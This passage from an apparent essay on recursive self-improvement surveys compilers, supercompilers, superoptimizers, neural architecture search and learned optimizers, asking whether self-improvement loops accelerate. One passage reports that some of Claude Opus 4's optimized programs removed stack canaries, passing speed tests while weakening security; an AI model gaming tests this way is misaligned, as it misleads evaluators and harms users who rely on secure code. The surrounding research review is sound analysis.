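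Driving often produces larger and larger expressions that never repeat, so folding can't be applied. The remedy is **generalization**, which replaces part of an expression with a variable so that later expressions match it. Turchin (1986) describes how this reduces an infinite process to a finite set of "basic" configurations, from which the supercompiler can build the new program. But generalization discards information that might have allowed further improvement, so the supercompiler has to generalize enough to finish without generalizing so much that it achieves very little.

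### Turchin's metasystem transitions

Turchin saw self-application as an example of a metasystem transition, his term for the creation of a system that examines, controls and manipulates another system. He regarded the major steps of evolution as transitions of this kind. A supercompiler that operates on a program is a metasystem of that program, and a supercompiler that operates on a supercompiler is one level higher. This raised the hope that repeated self-application would bring new levels of ability.

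The Futamura projections give some support to the idea that moving up a level produces a program that does something different. The second projection produces a compiler, and the third produces a compiler generator. But the fourth only reproduces the generator, so moving up a level does not always produce something new.

Supercompilers themselves took much longer to reach this point. In 1993 Jones and colleagues wrote that nobody had applied one to itself in full generality without annotating it by hand, partly because of the difficulty of making it finish. The first self-applicable model came from Nemytykh, Pinchuk and Turchin (1996), in *A Self-Applicable supercompiler*. They blamed the delay on the more intricate logic of supercompilation, and credited three features of their design:

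- It works on a restricted version of Turchin's programming language, Refal.
- It carries out driving by transforming graphs that represent the matching of patterns.
- It runs parts of a program directly whenever it can, instead of simulating them step by step.

Nemytykh and colleagues showed on test examples that supercompiler self-application was feasible. This was a technical achievement, but as with a compiler, even a successful self-application should yield only a faster supercompiler that makes the same improvements to other programs. It is therefore not evidence of the rising levels of ability that Turchin's larger theory suggests.

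### A limit of a constant factor

Lars Ole Andersen and Carsten Gomard proved that standard partial evaluation can speed up a program by at most a factor that does not depend on the input supplied later. If the original program's running time grows with the square of that input's size, the specialized program's does too. Specialists call this constant-factor improvement a linear speedup.

The proof, which Jones and colleagues reproduce, divides the original program's steps into those the specializer can carry out in advance and those that must wait for the remaining input. If specialization finishes after K steps, an ordinary run can never contain K or more advance steps in a row, because specialization would have had to carry them all out too. So there are at most K − 1 advance steps for each step that has to wait, and removing them makes the program at most K times as fast.

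The result holds only if specialization finishes and every step takes about the same time. It also assumes that the specializer only calculates known values, follows calls and jumps, and makes separate versions of parts of the program for different known values. The specializer may not store answers for reuse, merge repeated calculations or discard unnecessary ones, any of which could save far more.

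The constant can still be large, and it can depend on the known input. A simple program that searches a text for a pattern may take time proportional to the pattern's length times the text's length. Specializing one such program to a fixed pattern made its time proportional to the text's length alone, so the speedup grew with the pattern's length. In another test, Jones and colleagues specialized the same interpreter to three programs and measured speedups of 6.8, 9.2 and 20.3. The largest was for a loop of ten jumps in a row, which the specializer could follow entirely in advance.

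Morten Heine Sørensen proved a similar limit for positive supercompilation, a simplified form of Turchin's method. The main condition, given in Hamilton's *The Next 700 Program Transformers* (2021), is that the supercompiler must not merge identical expressions when it generalizes. If it may merge them, it can reduce one contrived program's running time from exponential to linear. But Hamilton finds that few useful programs benefit, since programmers rarely write such inefficient code.

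A constant-factor limit would not prevent runaway growth on its own. If each round of self-application made a system twice as fast, ten rounds would make it 1,024 times as fast, even though every round stayed within the limit. A specializer stops getting faster because it soon finds nothing more to speed up in its own code.

### Distillation gets past the limit

Distillation, which Hamilton introduced in 2007, can change how a program's running time grows. His main example is a simple program for reversing a list. It removes the first item, reverses the rest, and then goes through the result to attach the removed item at the end. For 1,000 items, these passes take about 500,000 steps. A better program moves the items one at a time onto the front of a new list, which takes about 1,000 steps.

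Positive supercompilation does not find the better program. Driving the original program yields an expression that appends one item to a reversed list, then one that appends two, then three. Because these expressions keep growing, the supercompiler has to generalize, and the resulting program is no faster than the original.

Distillation compares what the expressions do instead of how they are written. It first supercompiles each one into a graph of all the steps the expression could take. The graph for attaching one item walks along the list and adds the item at the end. The graph for attaching two also walks along the list only once, then adds both. The two graphs differ only at the end, so distillation replaces that part with a variable, which becomes the new list in the faster program. *Repeated Recursion Unfolding for Super-Linear Speedup within Bounds* (2020) also credits distillation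 with changing the growth rate on some examples.

The extra power comes from folding and generalizing whole graphs, where a supercompiler folds and generalizes single expressions. Hamilton extends the idea into an endless series of levels, with positive supercompilation at level 1 and distillation at level 2. Each level runs the level below and compares the graphs it produces. Without merging identical expressions, the largest possible speedup at level L grows as

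n^(L − 1)

where n is the size of the input. So the limit is a constant at level 1, proportional to n at level 2 and proportional to n² at level 3.

Each level seems to make more powerful optimizations possible, as Turchin's theory suggests, but Hamilton reports few further improvements in practice beyond level 2, because people seldom write programs inefficient enough to need them. This supports the view that returns diminish, at least for a method that only makes existing programs faster. It is weaker evidence about a system that can also choose new tasks or invent better algorithms for them.

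### Greater power made self-application harder

These systems suggest that a stronger program transformer can get less out of working on itself than a weaker one. Specializers that used annotations were less flexible than those that made decisions as they went, yet they were the first to produce small, fast compilers through self-application. Supercompilers, which are more powerful than either, were not successfully applied to themselves until 1996. A stronger transformer is usually a more complicated program, which makes it harder to improve.

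Erik Ruf and Daniel Weise avoided the problem by using a large, strong specializer to specialize a smaller, weaker one, which gave them a compiler. This fits Minsky's 1966 remark about programs that could only improve simpler ones. But it is weak evidence about AI, because people designed each of these transformers and none could learn to understand itself better.

Engineers stopped relying on self-application even where it worked. According to Glück, the modern approach is to write compiler generators by hand, using lessons from the ones specializers had produced. The first projection, in which the specializer works only on an interpreter, is still used in practice. Truffle, a framework for building fast implementations of programming languages, specializes an interpreter to the program it is running. A tool called weval, described in 2025, does the same for interpreters compiled to WebAssembly,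 a portable low-level code format. Supercompilation also continues in tools such as Mazeppa, which is meant as a building block for compilers of functional languages.

The specialized specializer works in the same way as the original, but faster, so k falls to zero once the generator reproduces itself. Self-application would keep producing gains only if it led to a better method of specialization. Distillation was a better method, but a person invented it.

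## How far superoptimizers get and what each further step costs

A superoptimizer searches through possible programs, so it can find improvements its designers never thought of, while compilers, specializers and supercompilers apply methods that people worked out in advance. The search requires no understanding of the code, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the length of the program.

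### Massalin's exhaustive search

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) gave the method its name. The user supplies a short machine-code program and a set of allowed instructions. The superoptimizer generates every sequence of one instruction, then of two, and so on, until it finds a sequence that computes the same function as the original program. By then it has tried every shorter sequence, so the result is the shortest program those instructions allow.

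Massalin's main example is the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A C compiler turned it into nine instructions. Most programmers would write eight, using comparisons and jumps, and clever ones could manage six. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no jumps. It relies on the carry, a bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction overflowed. The input starts in register d0, and the answer ends up in register d1.

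1. Add d0 to itself. This pushes the sign of x into the carry, which becomes 1 if x is negative.
2. Subtract d1 and the carry from d1. Whatever d1 held before, it now holds −1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract d0 and the carry from zero. This sets the carry to 1 unless x is zero.
4. Add d1 and the carry to d1.

| x | d1 after step 2 | Carry after step 3 | d1 after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
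| negative | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| positive | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The faster Massalin's superoptimizer could reject wrong programs, the longer the programs it could find. At first it worked out the full logical formula for each candidate, so it checked only about 40 a second and could reach three instructions in a reasonable time. Massalin then had it run each candidate on chosen inputs instead. For signum, these began with −1000, 0 and 456, which were enough to reject most wrong programs, and continued with every number from −1024 to 1024. This raised the speed to 50,000 candidates a second, and the superoptimizer reached 12 instructions in several hours. Massalin manually checked the programs that passed and had not yet found a wrong one.

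### What one more instruction costs

As an illustration, suppose there are 50 choices for each instruction, counting both the operation and the registers it uses. There are then 50ⁿ sequences of length n. This is how long it would take to test them all at 50,000 a second:

| Length | Sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 313 million | 1.7 hours |
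| 6 | 15.6 billion | 3.6 days |
| 7 | 781 billion | 6 months |
| 8 | 39 trillion | 25 years |

Searching sequences one instruction longer in the same time takes a 50-fold speedup, so doubling a searcher's speed lengthens the sequences it can search by only ln 2 / ln 50 = 0.18 instructions.

Massalin's superoptimizer searched far fewer than 50 choices per instruction. With 50, a 12-instruction search would have taken about 155 million years. It finished in about five hours, which implies an average of only five or six choices. According to *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012), Massalin had to limit the search to between 10 and 15 kinds of instruction. The superoptimizer also skipped many sequences that could not be part of a shortest program. Even with five or six choices, doubling the search speed adds only about 0.4 instructions to the program length it can search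 in the same time.

Suppose a superoptimizer runs on its own code, and each further instruction of reach makes that code 50% faster, which is a generous assumption. With 50 choices per instruction, doubling its speed extends its reach by 0.18 instructions, which makes it another 7% faster, or about a tenth of a doubling. So k, measured in doublings of speed, is about 0.1, and after an initial doubling the total gain levels off at about 2.2 times the original speed. With five or six choices, k would be about 0.24. For k to reach 1, each further instruction of reach would have to multiply the speed by the number of choices. Real loops would probably do worse, because sequences come in whole instructions, so doubling the speed will often reveal nothing new.

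Reducing the number of possible instructions helps far more than searching faster. Going from 50 choices to 25 makes a six-instruction search 2⁶ = 64 times smaller. Massalin's superoptimizer could reduce its own choices a little. It kept a table of sequences that have the same effect as a shorter one, and it skipped any candidate containing one of them, since that candidate couldn't be a shortest program. People could fill in the table, but the superoptimizer could also find entries by searching short sequences with the full logical check. These entries then made longer searches faster, which is a small but real case of an improver improving itself. But a table that covers all sequences of n instructions needs 50ⁿ entries, so it soon becomes too large as well.

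### Storing the results as rules

A search that is too slow to run every time a program is compiled may still be worth running once. Bansal and Aiken (2006), in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, used such a search to build a peephole optimizer, which looks at short runs of neighbouring instructions and replaces any that match one of its rules with a better sequence. People usually write these rules by hand, a few hundred in all.

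Bansal and Aiken's system collected instruction sequences from existing programs. It then generated all possible short sequences, ran each on two random machine states, and looked for collected sequences that gave the same results. If a stricter test confirmed that two sequences were equivalent, the system stored the more efficient one as a replacement for the other. It also treated sequences as the same if they differed only in naming. For example, on a machine with eight registers, there are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to copy one register to another, but the search needs to consider only one.

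With the stored rules, some compute-intensive routines ran 1.7 to 10 times as fast as they did when compiled by a conventional optimizing compiler. However, the system could replace at most six instructions with at most three. Its rules were also less general than handwritten ones, though it made up for this by finding many more of them. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) addresses the lack of generality by using a language model to turn a single missed optimization into a general rule, including the conditions under which it holds. Storing results remains useful, and *EPSO* (2025) does it for BPF bytecode, a format for small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel.

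### Random search with partial credit

Some improvements can't be reached by a series of small replacements. Schkufza and colleagues give the example of Montgomery multiplication, a routine in the OpenSSL encryption library. The code produced by the compiler GCC does the routine's main multiplication in four parts and then combines them, although the processor can do it with a single instruction. No series of small replacements leads from GCC's version to the better one.

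The superoptimizer STOKE makes random changes to a program, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two of them. It gives each version a penalty based on how many bits of its output are wrong on a set of test inputs and how long its instructions should take to run. STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the penalty, and occasionally keeps one that raises it to avoid getting stuck. To find new algorithms, it also starts from random instructions and ignores speed until it has a correct program.

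The random search works because the penalty is lower for partly correct answers, so STOKE can get one part of the output right, keep it, and then work on the rest. The search also depends on fast tests. STOKE could run nearly 500,000 test cases a second but fewer than 100 full proofs of equivalence, so it attempted a proof only when a candidate had passed all its tests.

For Montgomery multiplication, STOKE found an 11-instruction program that ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten code. At the rate given by Proebsting's law, compiler research would take about 12 years to produce a 1.6-fold speedup. The processor has nearly 400 kinds of instruction, which can form more than 10²⁸ sequences of 11 even before counting the choice of registers.

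In exchange, STOKE gave up completeness, so it may miss the best program and has no way to check whether it has. It failed to build correct programs from scratch for 3 of 25 standard bit-manipulation problems, including rounding a number up to the next power of two. The correct result for that problem has a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong and scores as nearly correct. STOKE also couldn't optimize loops as a whole. Its code for a simple loop that doubles every number in a list was slower than GCC's.

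Different kinds of search fail on different problems, so combining them helps. In *Scaling up Superoptimization*, Phothilimthana, Thakur and colleagues (2016) solved 29 of 32 test problems with a cooperative search, whereas earlier superoptimizers consistently solved 9 to 16.

### Souper and the Clang compiler

*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) uses a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to search for replacement code. The solver first finds a combination of instructions and constants that gives the right answer on a few inputs. It then looks for any other input on which the new code and the old would give different results. If it finds one, Souper adds that input to the list and tries again; otherwise, the solver has proved the replacement correct. This method can find constants that would take far too long to guess. Souper also found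 code in the Windows kernel that added 1 to a number between 0 and 31 and then checked whether the result exceeded 32, which it never can.

Souper still proves its optimizations correct, but it handles only integer calculations, without loops or memory access. Sasnauskas and colleagues ran it on the source code of LLVM and its compiler Clang. This is the closest any of these projects came to applying an optimizer to itself, since Souper runs as part of LLVM. To be safe, they allowed it only to replace calculations with constants.

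| | Without Souper | With Souper |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build LLVM and Clang | 13 minutes | 88 minutes (14 with stored results) |
| Size of the Clang program | 67.2 MB | 64.3 MB |
| Speed of Clang | baseline | 2% slower |

Souper made Clang 4.4% smaller but also slower. Sasnauskas and colleagues did not know why. Replacing a calculation with a constant should never hurt, and versions of Souper for earlier releases of LLVM had produced speedups. They suspected an unlucky interaction with LLVM's other optimizations. A solver had checked that every replacement preserved the program's meaning, but Souper's evaluator could only estimate whether a replacement would save time. Judged by speed, this change to Clang fell short of the entry threshold.

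Souper was more useful as a source of suggestions. It found more efficient versions of 935 of the 15,846 sequences taken from Windows kernel code. Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler already made many of these replacements, but engineers generalized 40 of the others by hand and added them to the compiler. The new rules made a complete build of Windows about 0.02% smaller. Each suggestion that compiler developers adopt leaves less for Souper to find.

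Superoptimization is still slow. *PrediPrune* (2025) reports that compiling a standard set of benchmark programs with Souper takes about 37 hours. Its method trains a small neural network to discard candidates that the solver would probably reject. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) still describes a gap between conventional optimizers, which make millions of decisions in milliseconds but stop early, and superoptimizers, which search exhaustively.

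### Pruning the search for tensor programs

Tensor programs are the large array calculations, such as matrix multiplications, that neural networks consist of. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mirage*, built a superoptimizer for them that combines basic operations into new programs for graphics processors. They measured the cost of each further step with and without their main method of pruning:

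| Largest number of operations in a block | Search time with pruning | Search time without pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 6 | 16 seconds | 5.5 hours |
| 7 | 22 seconds | more than 10 hours |
| 11 | 28 seconds | more than 10 hours |

Without pruning, adding a sixth operation made the search 26 times as long. The best program for this example needed 11 operations. If each further operation had also multiplied the search time by 26, the search would have taken about 7,500 years.

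Mirage prunes its search by checking whether each partial result could be part of the answer. If the goal is X·Z + Y·Z, it keeps X + Y, because (X + Y)·Z gives the same result, but discards X·Y, which has no use. The check uses simplified formulas that ignore most of the detail, so Mirage may miss some valid programs, such as those that multiply by a value and later divide by it.

Mirage's programs ran 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as the best existing ones, even for parts of language models that engineers had already optimized heavily. Complete models ran 1.1 to 1.9 times as fast as they did with the standard PyTorch software. These gains came with less certainty and some loss of generality, because Mirage accepts a program after comparing it with the original on random inputs, and this test is reliable only for a restricted class of calculations. Repeating the test can make the chance of error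 as small as desired, though Wu and colleagues ran it only once per candidate and observed no errors.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its attempts earn, to produce routines for sorting a handful of items (*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023). LLVM's engineers added its routines for three, four and five items to their standard C++ library.

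The gains were large only for short lists. DeepMind's summary, which ericjmorey quotes on the forum lemm.ee, gives speedups of up to 70% for short sequences but about 1.7% for more than 250,000 items. A program that sorts a long list divides it into smaller and smaller parts and uses these routines only at the end. If the routines became 70% faster but the whole sort became only 1.7% faster, the routines originally took up about 4% of the running time. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in its own tests. With one set of AlphaDev's routines, a quicksort program handled 10,000 randomly ordered items about 1.25 times as fast, but the advantage shrank as lists grew.

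A month after DeepMind's announcement, Neri's *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presented a simple hand-written routine for sorting three items that seemed faster than AlphaDev's. In single online runs, which are weak evidence, it was about 6% faster when compiled with Clang and 24% faster with GCC. Newer versions of both compilers turned Neri's routine into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, so the shortest program may not be the fastest. Ullrich and Hack later returned to enumeration to generate sorting routines of this kind.

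### Language models as superoptimizers

Language models can propose changes to much longer programs. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) collected 8,072 programs averaging 130 lines of assembly code, a readable form of machine code. Programs in earlier collections had at most 15 lines and no loops. The researchers took 200 of their programs, gave 23 language models GCC's most optimized version of each, and asked for a faster one. If a model's version failed any test or ran more slowly, they kept GCC's and counted the speedup as 1.

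Fifteen of the 23 models gained 5% or less on average. DeepSeek-R1 produced no valid assembly code because it used up its output on analysis. The best model, Claude Opus 4, passed the tests on about half of the programs and achieved an average speedup of 1.43x. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The results also show that an evaluator can make an unreliable improver useful. GPT-5 passed the tests on only 6% of programs but still averaged a speedup of 1.13. The programs that passed must therefore have run about three times as fast as GCC's, and the tests kept the other 94% from doing any harm.

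Wei and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by rewarding it for correct programs in proportion to their speed. The share of its programs that passed rose from 61% to 95%, and the average speedup rose from 1.10× to 1.46×. Choosing the best of eight attempts raised the trained model's average speedup to 1.93×. The untrained model did nearly as well with eight attempts as the trained model with one, so the training helped about as much as an eightfold increase in search.

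This approach gives up proof of equivalence. Existing equivalence checkers can't handle programs this complex, so Wei and colleagues relied on tests, which detect only the faults they cover. Some of Claude Opus 4's versions had removed stack canaries, values that help a program detect when something has overwritten its memory. Removing them saves time and passes the tests but makes the program less secure. It is unclear how much of the measured speedup came from such changes. Some newer projects, including LLM-VeriOpt (cited in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, 2026), use formal checks to guide the model.

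The trained model also depended on the compiler. When Wei and colleagues gave it only the C source code, without GCC's assembly code to start from, none of its output compiled.

### Improving code and improving the search

Massalin's superoptimizer, about 300 lines of assembly code, produced better programs than clever programmers did, without any understanding of them. STOKE made random changes to code and produced a better result than an expert. Both passed the entry threshold with almost no intelligence, working on short pieces of code, where checking is exact and takes little compute.

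Defenders of a higher threshold can reply that none of these systems redesigned its own search. People devised the test inputs, stored rules, partial credit and pruning, and these accounted for most of the progress. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) used machine learning to tune how STOKE chooses its random changes, and PrediPrune learned which of Souper's candidates to skip. These are only partial exceptions, because people decided what each system could adjust.

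The reply is right about the record, but the time it takes to check a change may explain that record better than a lack of intelligence does. To test a change to a short program, STOKE runs the program on a few inputs, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. To test a change to STOKE's search, somebody has to run the whole search again and see whether it finds better programs. Schkufza and colleagues allowed each phase of the search 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 computers. In 30 minutes, STOKE can run nearly 900 million test cases at its usual rate. An improver that has time for only a few dozen trials has to make much better guesses.

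## Automated search for neural network designs and training rules

Testing a change to a neural network's design usually means training a network, which can take hours. From 2016, researchers automated this work with searches that tried thousands of designs. The designs they found often matched human designs and sometimes beat them. But people had chosen the range of designs to search, and most of the gain came from that choice.

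### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others, called child networks. For image recognition, the loop has four steps:

1. The controller describes a child network one choice at a time. For each layer, it picks the size and number of the filters that scan the image, and which earlier layers to take input from.
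2. The system builds the child and trains it for 50 passes through the training images.
3. The child classifies 5,000 images that it did not train on. Its best accuracy over the last five passes, cubed, is the reward.
4. An update rule adjusts the controller so that choices that led to high rewards become more likely.

The system trained 12,800 child networks in all, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, puts the time at two weeks, or about 31 years of work for a single GPU. The best network had an error rate of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best human design of a similar kind had an error rate of 3.74%, and a variant of that design that used one more human technique had 3.46%.

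Zoph and Le did part of the designing themselves. The controller's first good network had an error rate of 5.50%. They then allowed two pooling layers, which shrink the image partway through, and had the controller design in blocks of three layers. These changes cut the error to 4.47%, and they cut it to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. They also gave the controller the option of using skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow it and which people had already found to work well. Removing these connections from the first network raised its error to 7.97%.

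The controller also designed a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a network that reads text one word at a time, and it beat the LSTM, the standard human design. Zoph and Le tested the new cell in a translation system. They didn't build the next controller from it, though this was the obvious recursive step because the controller was itself made of LSTM cells. A better controller would probably have helped only a little, because nearly all the computation went into training the child networks.

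### Random search with the same budget

Zoph and Le reported that their controller found better designs than random search. Later methods cut the GPU time needed from years to days, mainly by having all candidate designs share one set of weights instead of training each from scratch. But the random baselines for these later methods were weak. On a standard text benchmark, a method called ENAS was compared with one random design, and another, DARTS, with eight.

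Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing power as DARTS used. They dropped weak designs early in training, which let them try more than 300 in two GPU-days. They also tried random search with shared weights. The table gives each method's perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the network is choosing between, so lower is better.

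| Method | Perplexity | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Eight random designs | 59.4 | 2 |
| Random search, dropping weak designs early | 56.4 | 2 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | not known |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 1.25 |
| Best hand-designed network | 54.4 | none |

When Li and Talwalkar repeated the search with shared weights using different random numbers, they got 56.5 instead of 55.5. That difference is larger than the gap between DARTS and either kind of random search, so the ranking may be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error rate of 2.85% and ENAS had 2.89%. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers on new search methods and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

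In 2020, Yu and colleagues found that leading search methods did about as well, on average, as picking designs at random from the same space. Yang and colleagues compared eight methods on five image datasets that year and found that many struggled to beat the average design in their own search space. They also found that the training procedure and the hand-designed overall layout mattered more than the details the search chose.

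Careful search adds little when nearly every design in a space is good. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) measured how much a search could gain over random sampling on NASBench-101, a collection of image classifiers with known accuracies. The best of 2,000 random designs had 93.66% accuracy on average, and the best design in the whole collection had 94.18%. Even a perfect search could therefore have added only about half a percentage point, though the paper calls this a large margin.

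Random search is still competitive with more structured methods. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that it often matches or surpasses them on a fixed budget, because performance usually depends on only a few of the choices. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search and an evolutionary search each performed best on three of six tasks.

### Evolving learning rules

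A search can also start with far less human knowledge. In 2020 a Google team presented AutoML-Zero, which evolved complete learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. It began with empty programs, made random changes to them and kept the ones that learned best. It rediscovered linear regression and then two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent. On small image tasks, it then found more modern techniques, such as averaging a network's weights over the course of training. Because the search had so few constraints, almost all the possible programs were useless, and it had to test enormous numbers of them on very small problems. It mostly found techniques that researchers already knew.

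Later searches started from good human designs. In 2021 Google researchers evolved changes to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and called the result Primer. Primer's two main changes were squaring the output of one simple function and adding a small filter to the attention mechanism. The researchers reported that a Primer model with 1.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) matched a standard transformer using about a third of the computation. Nvidia later used the squared function in its Nemotron models.

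A similar search produced the Lion optimizer in 2023. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The standard optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. Lion keeps only the average of the gradients and uses only its sign, so every weight moves up or down by the same amount, apart from a general shrinking of the weights. The search started from AdamW's code, and people simplified the program it produced.

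Lion saves memory, but later tests did not find that it trains language models faster than AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers after carefully tuning each one. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it did worse relative to AdamW as models grew.

The fastest optimizers in the comparison, such as Muon, were designed by humans and treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Their advantage also shrank as models grew. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

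This matters for self-improvement because developers usually want each optimizer to train a larger model than the last. If an optimizer's advantage shrinks as models grow, each round contributes less to the next. But the shrinkage may come partly from poor settings. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) adjusted the settings systematically as models grew, and found a steady speedup of about 1.4 times for models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

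Wen and colleagues also found a larger gain that needed no new optimizer. Many papers had compared new optimizers with AdamW using settings taken from GPT-3. Changing one of those settings, the learning rate, made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. A search that used the old settings as its baseline could therefore have reported a doubling in speed without finding a better training rule.

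### Optimizers that train optimizers

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that does the job of AdamW. It takes in gradients and outputs changes to the weights of the model it trains. Training a learned optimizer takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learned optimizer trains a model on some task. In the outer loop, a second optimizer adjusts the learned optimizer's weights so that the inner training goes better. The second optimizer is usually Adam, the human-designed rule on which AdamW is based, but it can also be a learned optimizer.

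Using a learned optimizer to train its successor is the closest counterpart in machine learning to a compiler that compiles itself. Unlike a compiler's behaviour, a learned optimizer's behaviour depends on what trained it. A better trainer could therefore produce a better successor, and the process need not reach a fixed point after one useful round.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, used Adam, a human-designed optimizer, to train a learned optimizer on about 6,000 small tasks. This took roughly 60,000 processor cores for a month. They then used the learned optimizer to train new ones from scratch, which made no progress until they limited the size of the gradients, as they had done for Adam. With that limit, the new optimizers improved about as fast as they did under Adam for 10,000 outer steps. They then got worse, probably because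 the optimizer training them had only been trained on runs of about that length. One round of self-training therefore worked for a while but brought no clear gain over Adam.

Four months later, the same group removed Adam from the process in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021). They started with ten learned optimizers with random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks. It kept the better one and the optimizer that had been training it, and sometimes assigned a new trainer at random.

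At first the optimizers learned slowly or became unstable, because the optimizers training them were still untrained. After several days, they were about as good as Adam with the same learning rate for every task. They then improved faster and ended up better than Adam with its learning rate tuned for each task, at least on the kinds of task they had trained on. The hardware did not change during the run, so the acceleration suggests that k was above 1 for part of it.

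The low starting point explains much of the acceleration. Turning an optimizer that trains almost nothing into one as good as Adam speeds up the outer loop enormously, but a further 10% improvement speeds it up by only about 10%. Starting with Adam would also have skipped the first few days. The run used 500,000 cores for ten days, nearly three times as much processor time as training the 2020 optimizer with Adam had taken. It was too short to show how long the acceleration would have lasted.

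### VeLO reaches a limit

The group's next optimizer, VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), was much stronger. Training it took the equivalent of about 4,000 months on one of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. On about half of 83 small test tasks, VeLO needed less than a quarter as many steps as Adam with a tuned learning rate. The team then used VeLO to train other learned optimizers, including a new copy of its own design.

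| What VeLO trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Three small optimizers, each for a single task | matched or beat Adam on two, unstable on the third |
| A simple optimizer, for a few small tasks | matched tuned Adam |
| VeLO's own design, for the same small tasks | unstable at first; stable with larger batches, but behind tuned Adam |
| The 2020 optimizer's design, for the full set of tasks | kept improving |
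| VeLO's own design, for the full set of tasks | improved briefly, then became unstable |

In both full-scale runs, the new optimizers matched tuned Adam on more than half of the test tasks but then stopped improving. VeLO could train its simpler predecessor but could not reliably train an optimizer equal to itself, much like the programs Minsky described in 1966. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". They attributed this to the difference between training an optimizer and the other tasks VeLO had learned from, although those tasks had included training some learned optimizers.

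VeLO also fell behind human-designed optimizers on other tasks unlike those it was trained on, including models with more than about 500 million parameters and runs longer than 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer.

Outside tests of VeLO gave mixed results. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues ran it on four standard workloads and found that it was neither consistently better nor faster than ordinary optimizers with default settings. VeLO must be given the number of steps in a run in advance, and changing that number determined whether it reached some of the targets. But *PyLO* (2025) found VeLO competitive with Adam over 150,000 steps.

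The computation used to train VeLO also makes it doubtful that it passed the entry threshold. If VeLO makes a one-hour training run on one TPU four times as fast, it saves 45 minutes. Recovering the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it would take nearly four million such runs, even ignoring the extra computation VeLO needs at each step.

People have since reduced the compute needed far more than VeLO could have by training itself. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained a learned optimizer in 4.5 GPU-hours on four simple image tasks. VeLO took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, ignoring differences between chips. Celo2 nevertheless works on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, where VeLO fails. The team simplified the learned network's task by leaving the overall step size to the user and fixing the scale of the network's output, and they added a step borrowed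 from Muon.

Learned optimizers are now close to the best human-designed ones, though they still rely on them. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), an improved version of the learned optimizer Celo2 beat well-tuned AdamW on every task, but the human-designed Muon did best on the largest language model. The optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) matched Adam on BERT-Base, a language model far larger than any it was trained on, when Adam handled the first and last layers.

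### Changes of degree

These searches mostly found incremental changes, such as rearranging known parts, removing a running average or squaring a function. Learned optimizers do behave in new ways. VeLO, for example, learned a schedule of step sizes that no one had programmed. But for users, the benefit was still faster or easier training of the same models. The largest qualitative change in these years was the transformer, which people designed in 2017. If a few such innovations account for much of AI's progress, a self-improvement loop that only makes small adjustments will miss most of that progress.

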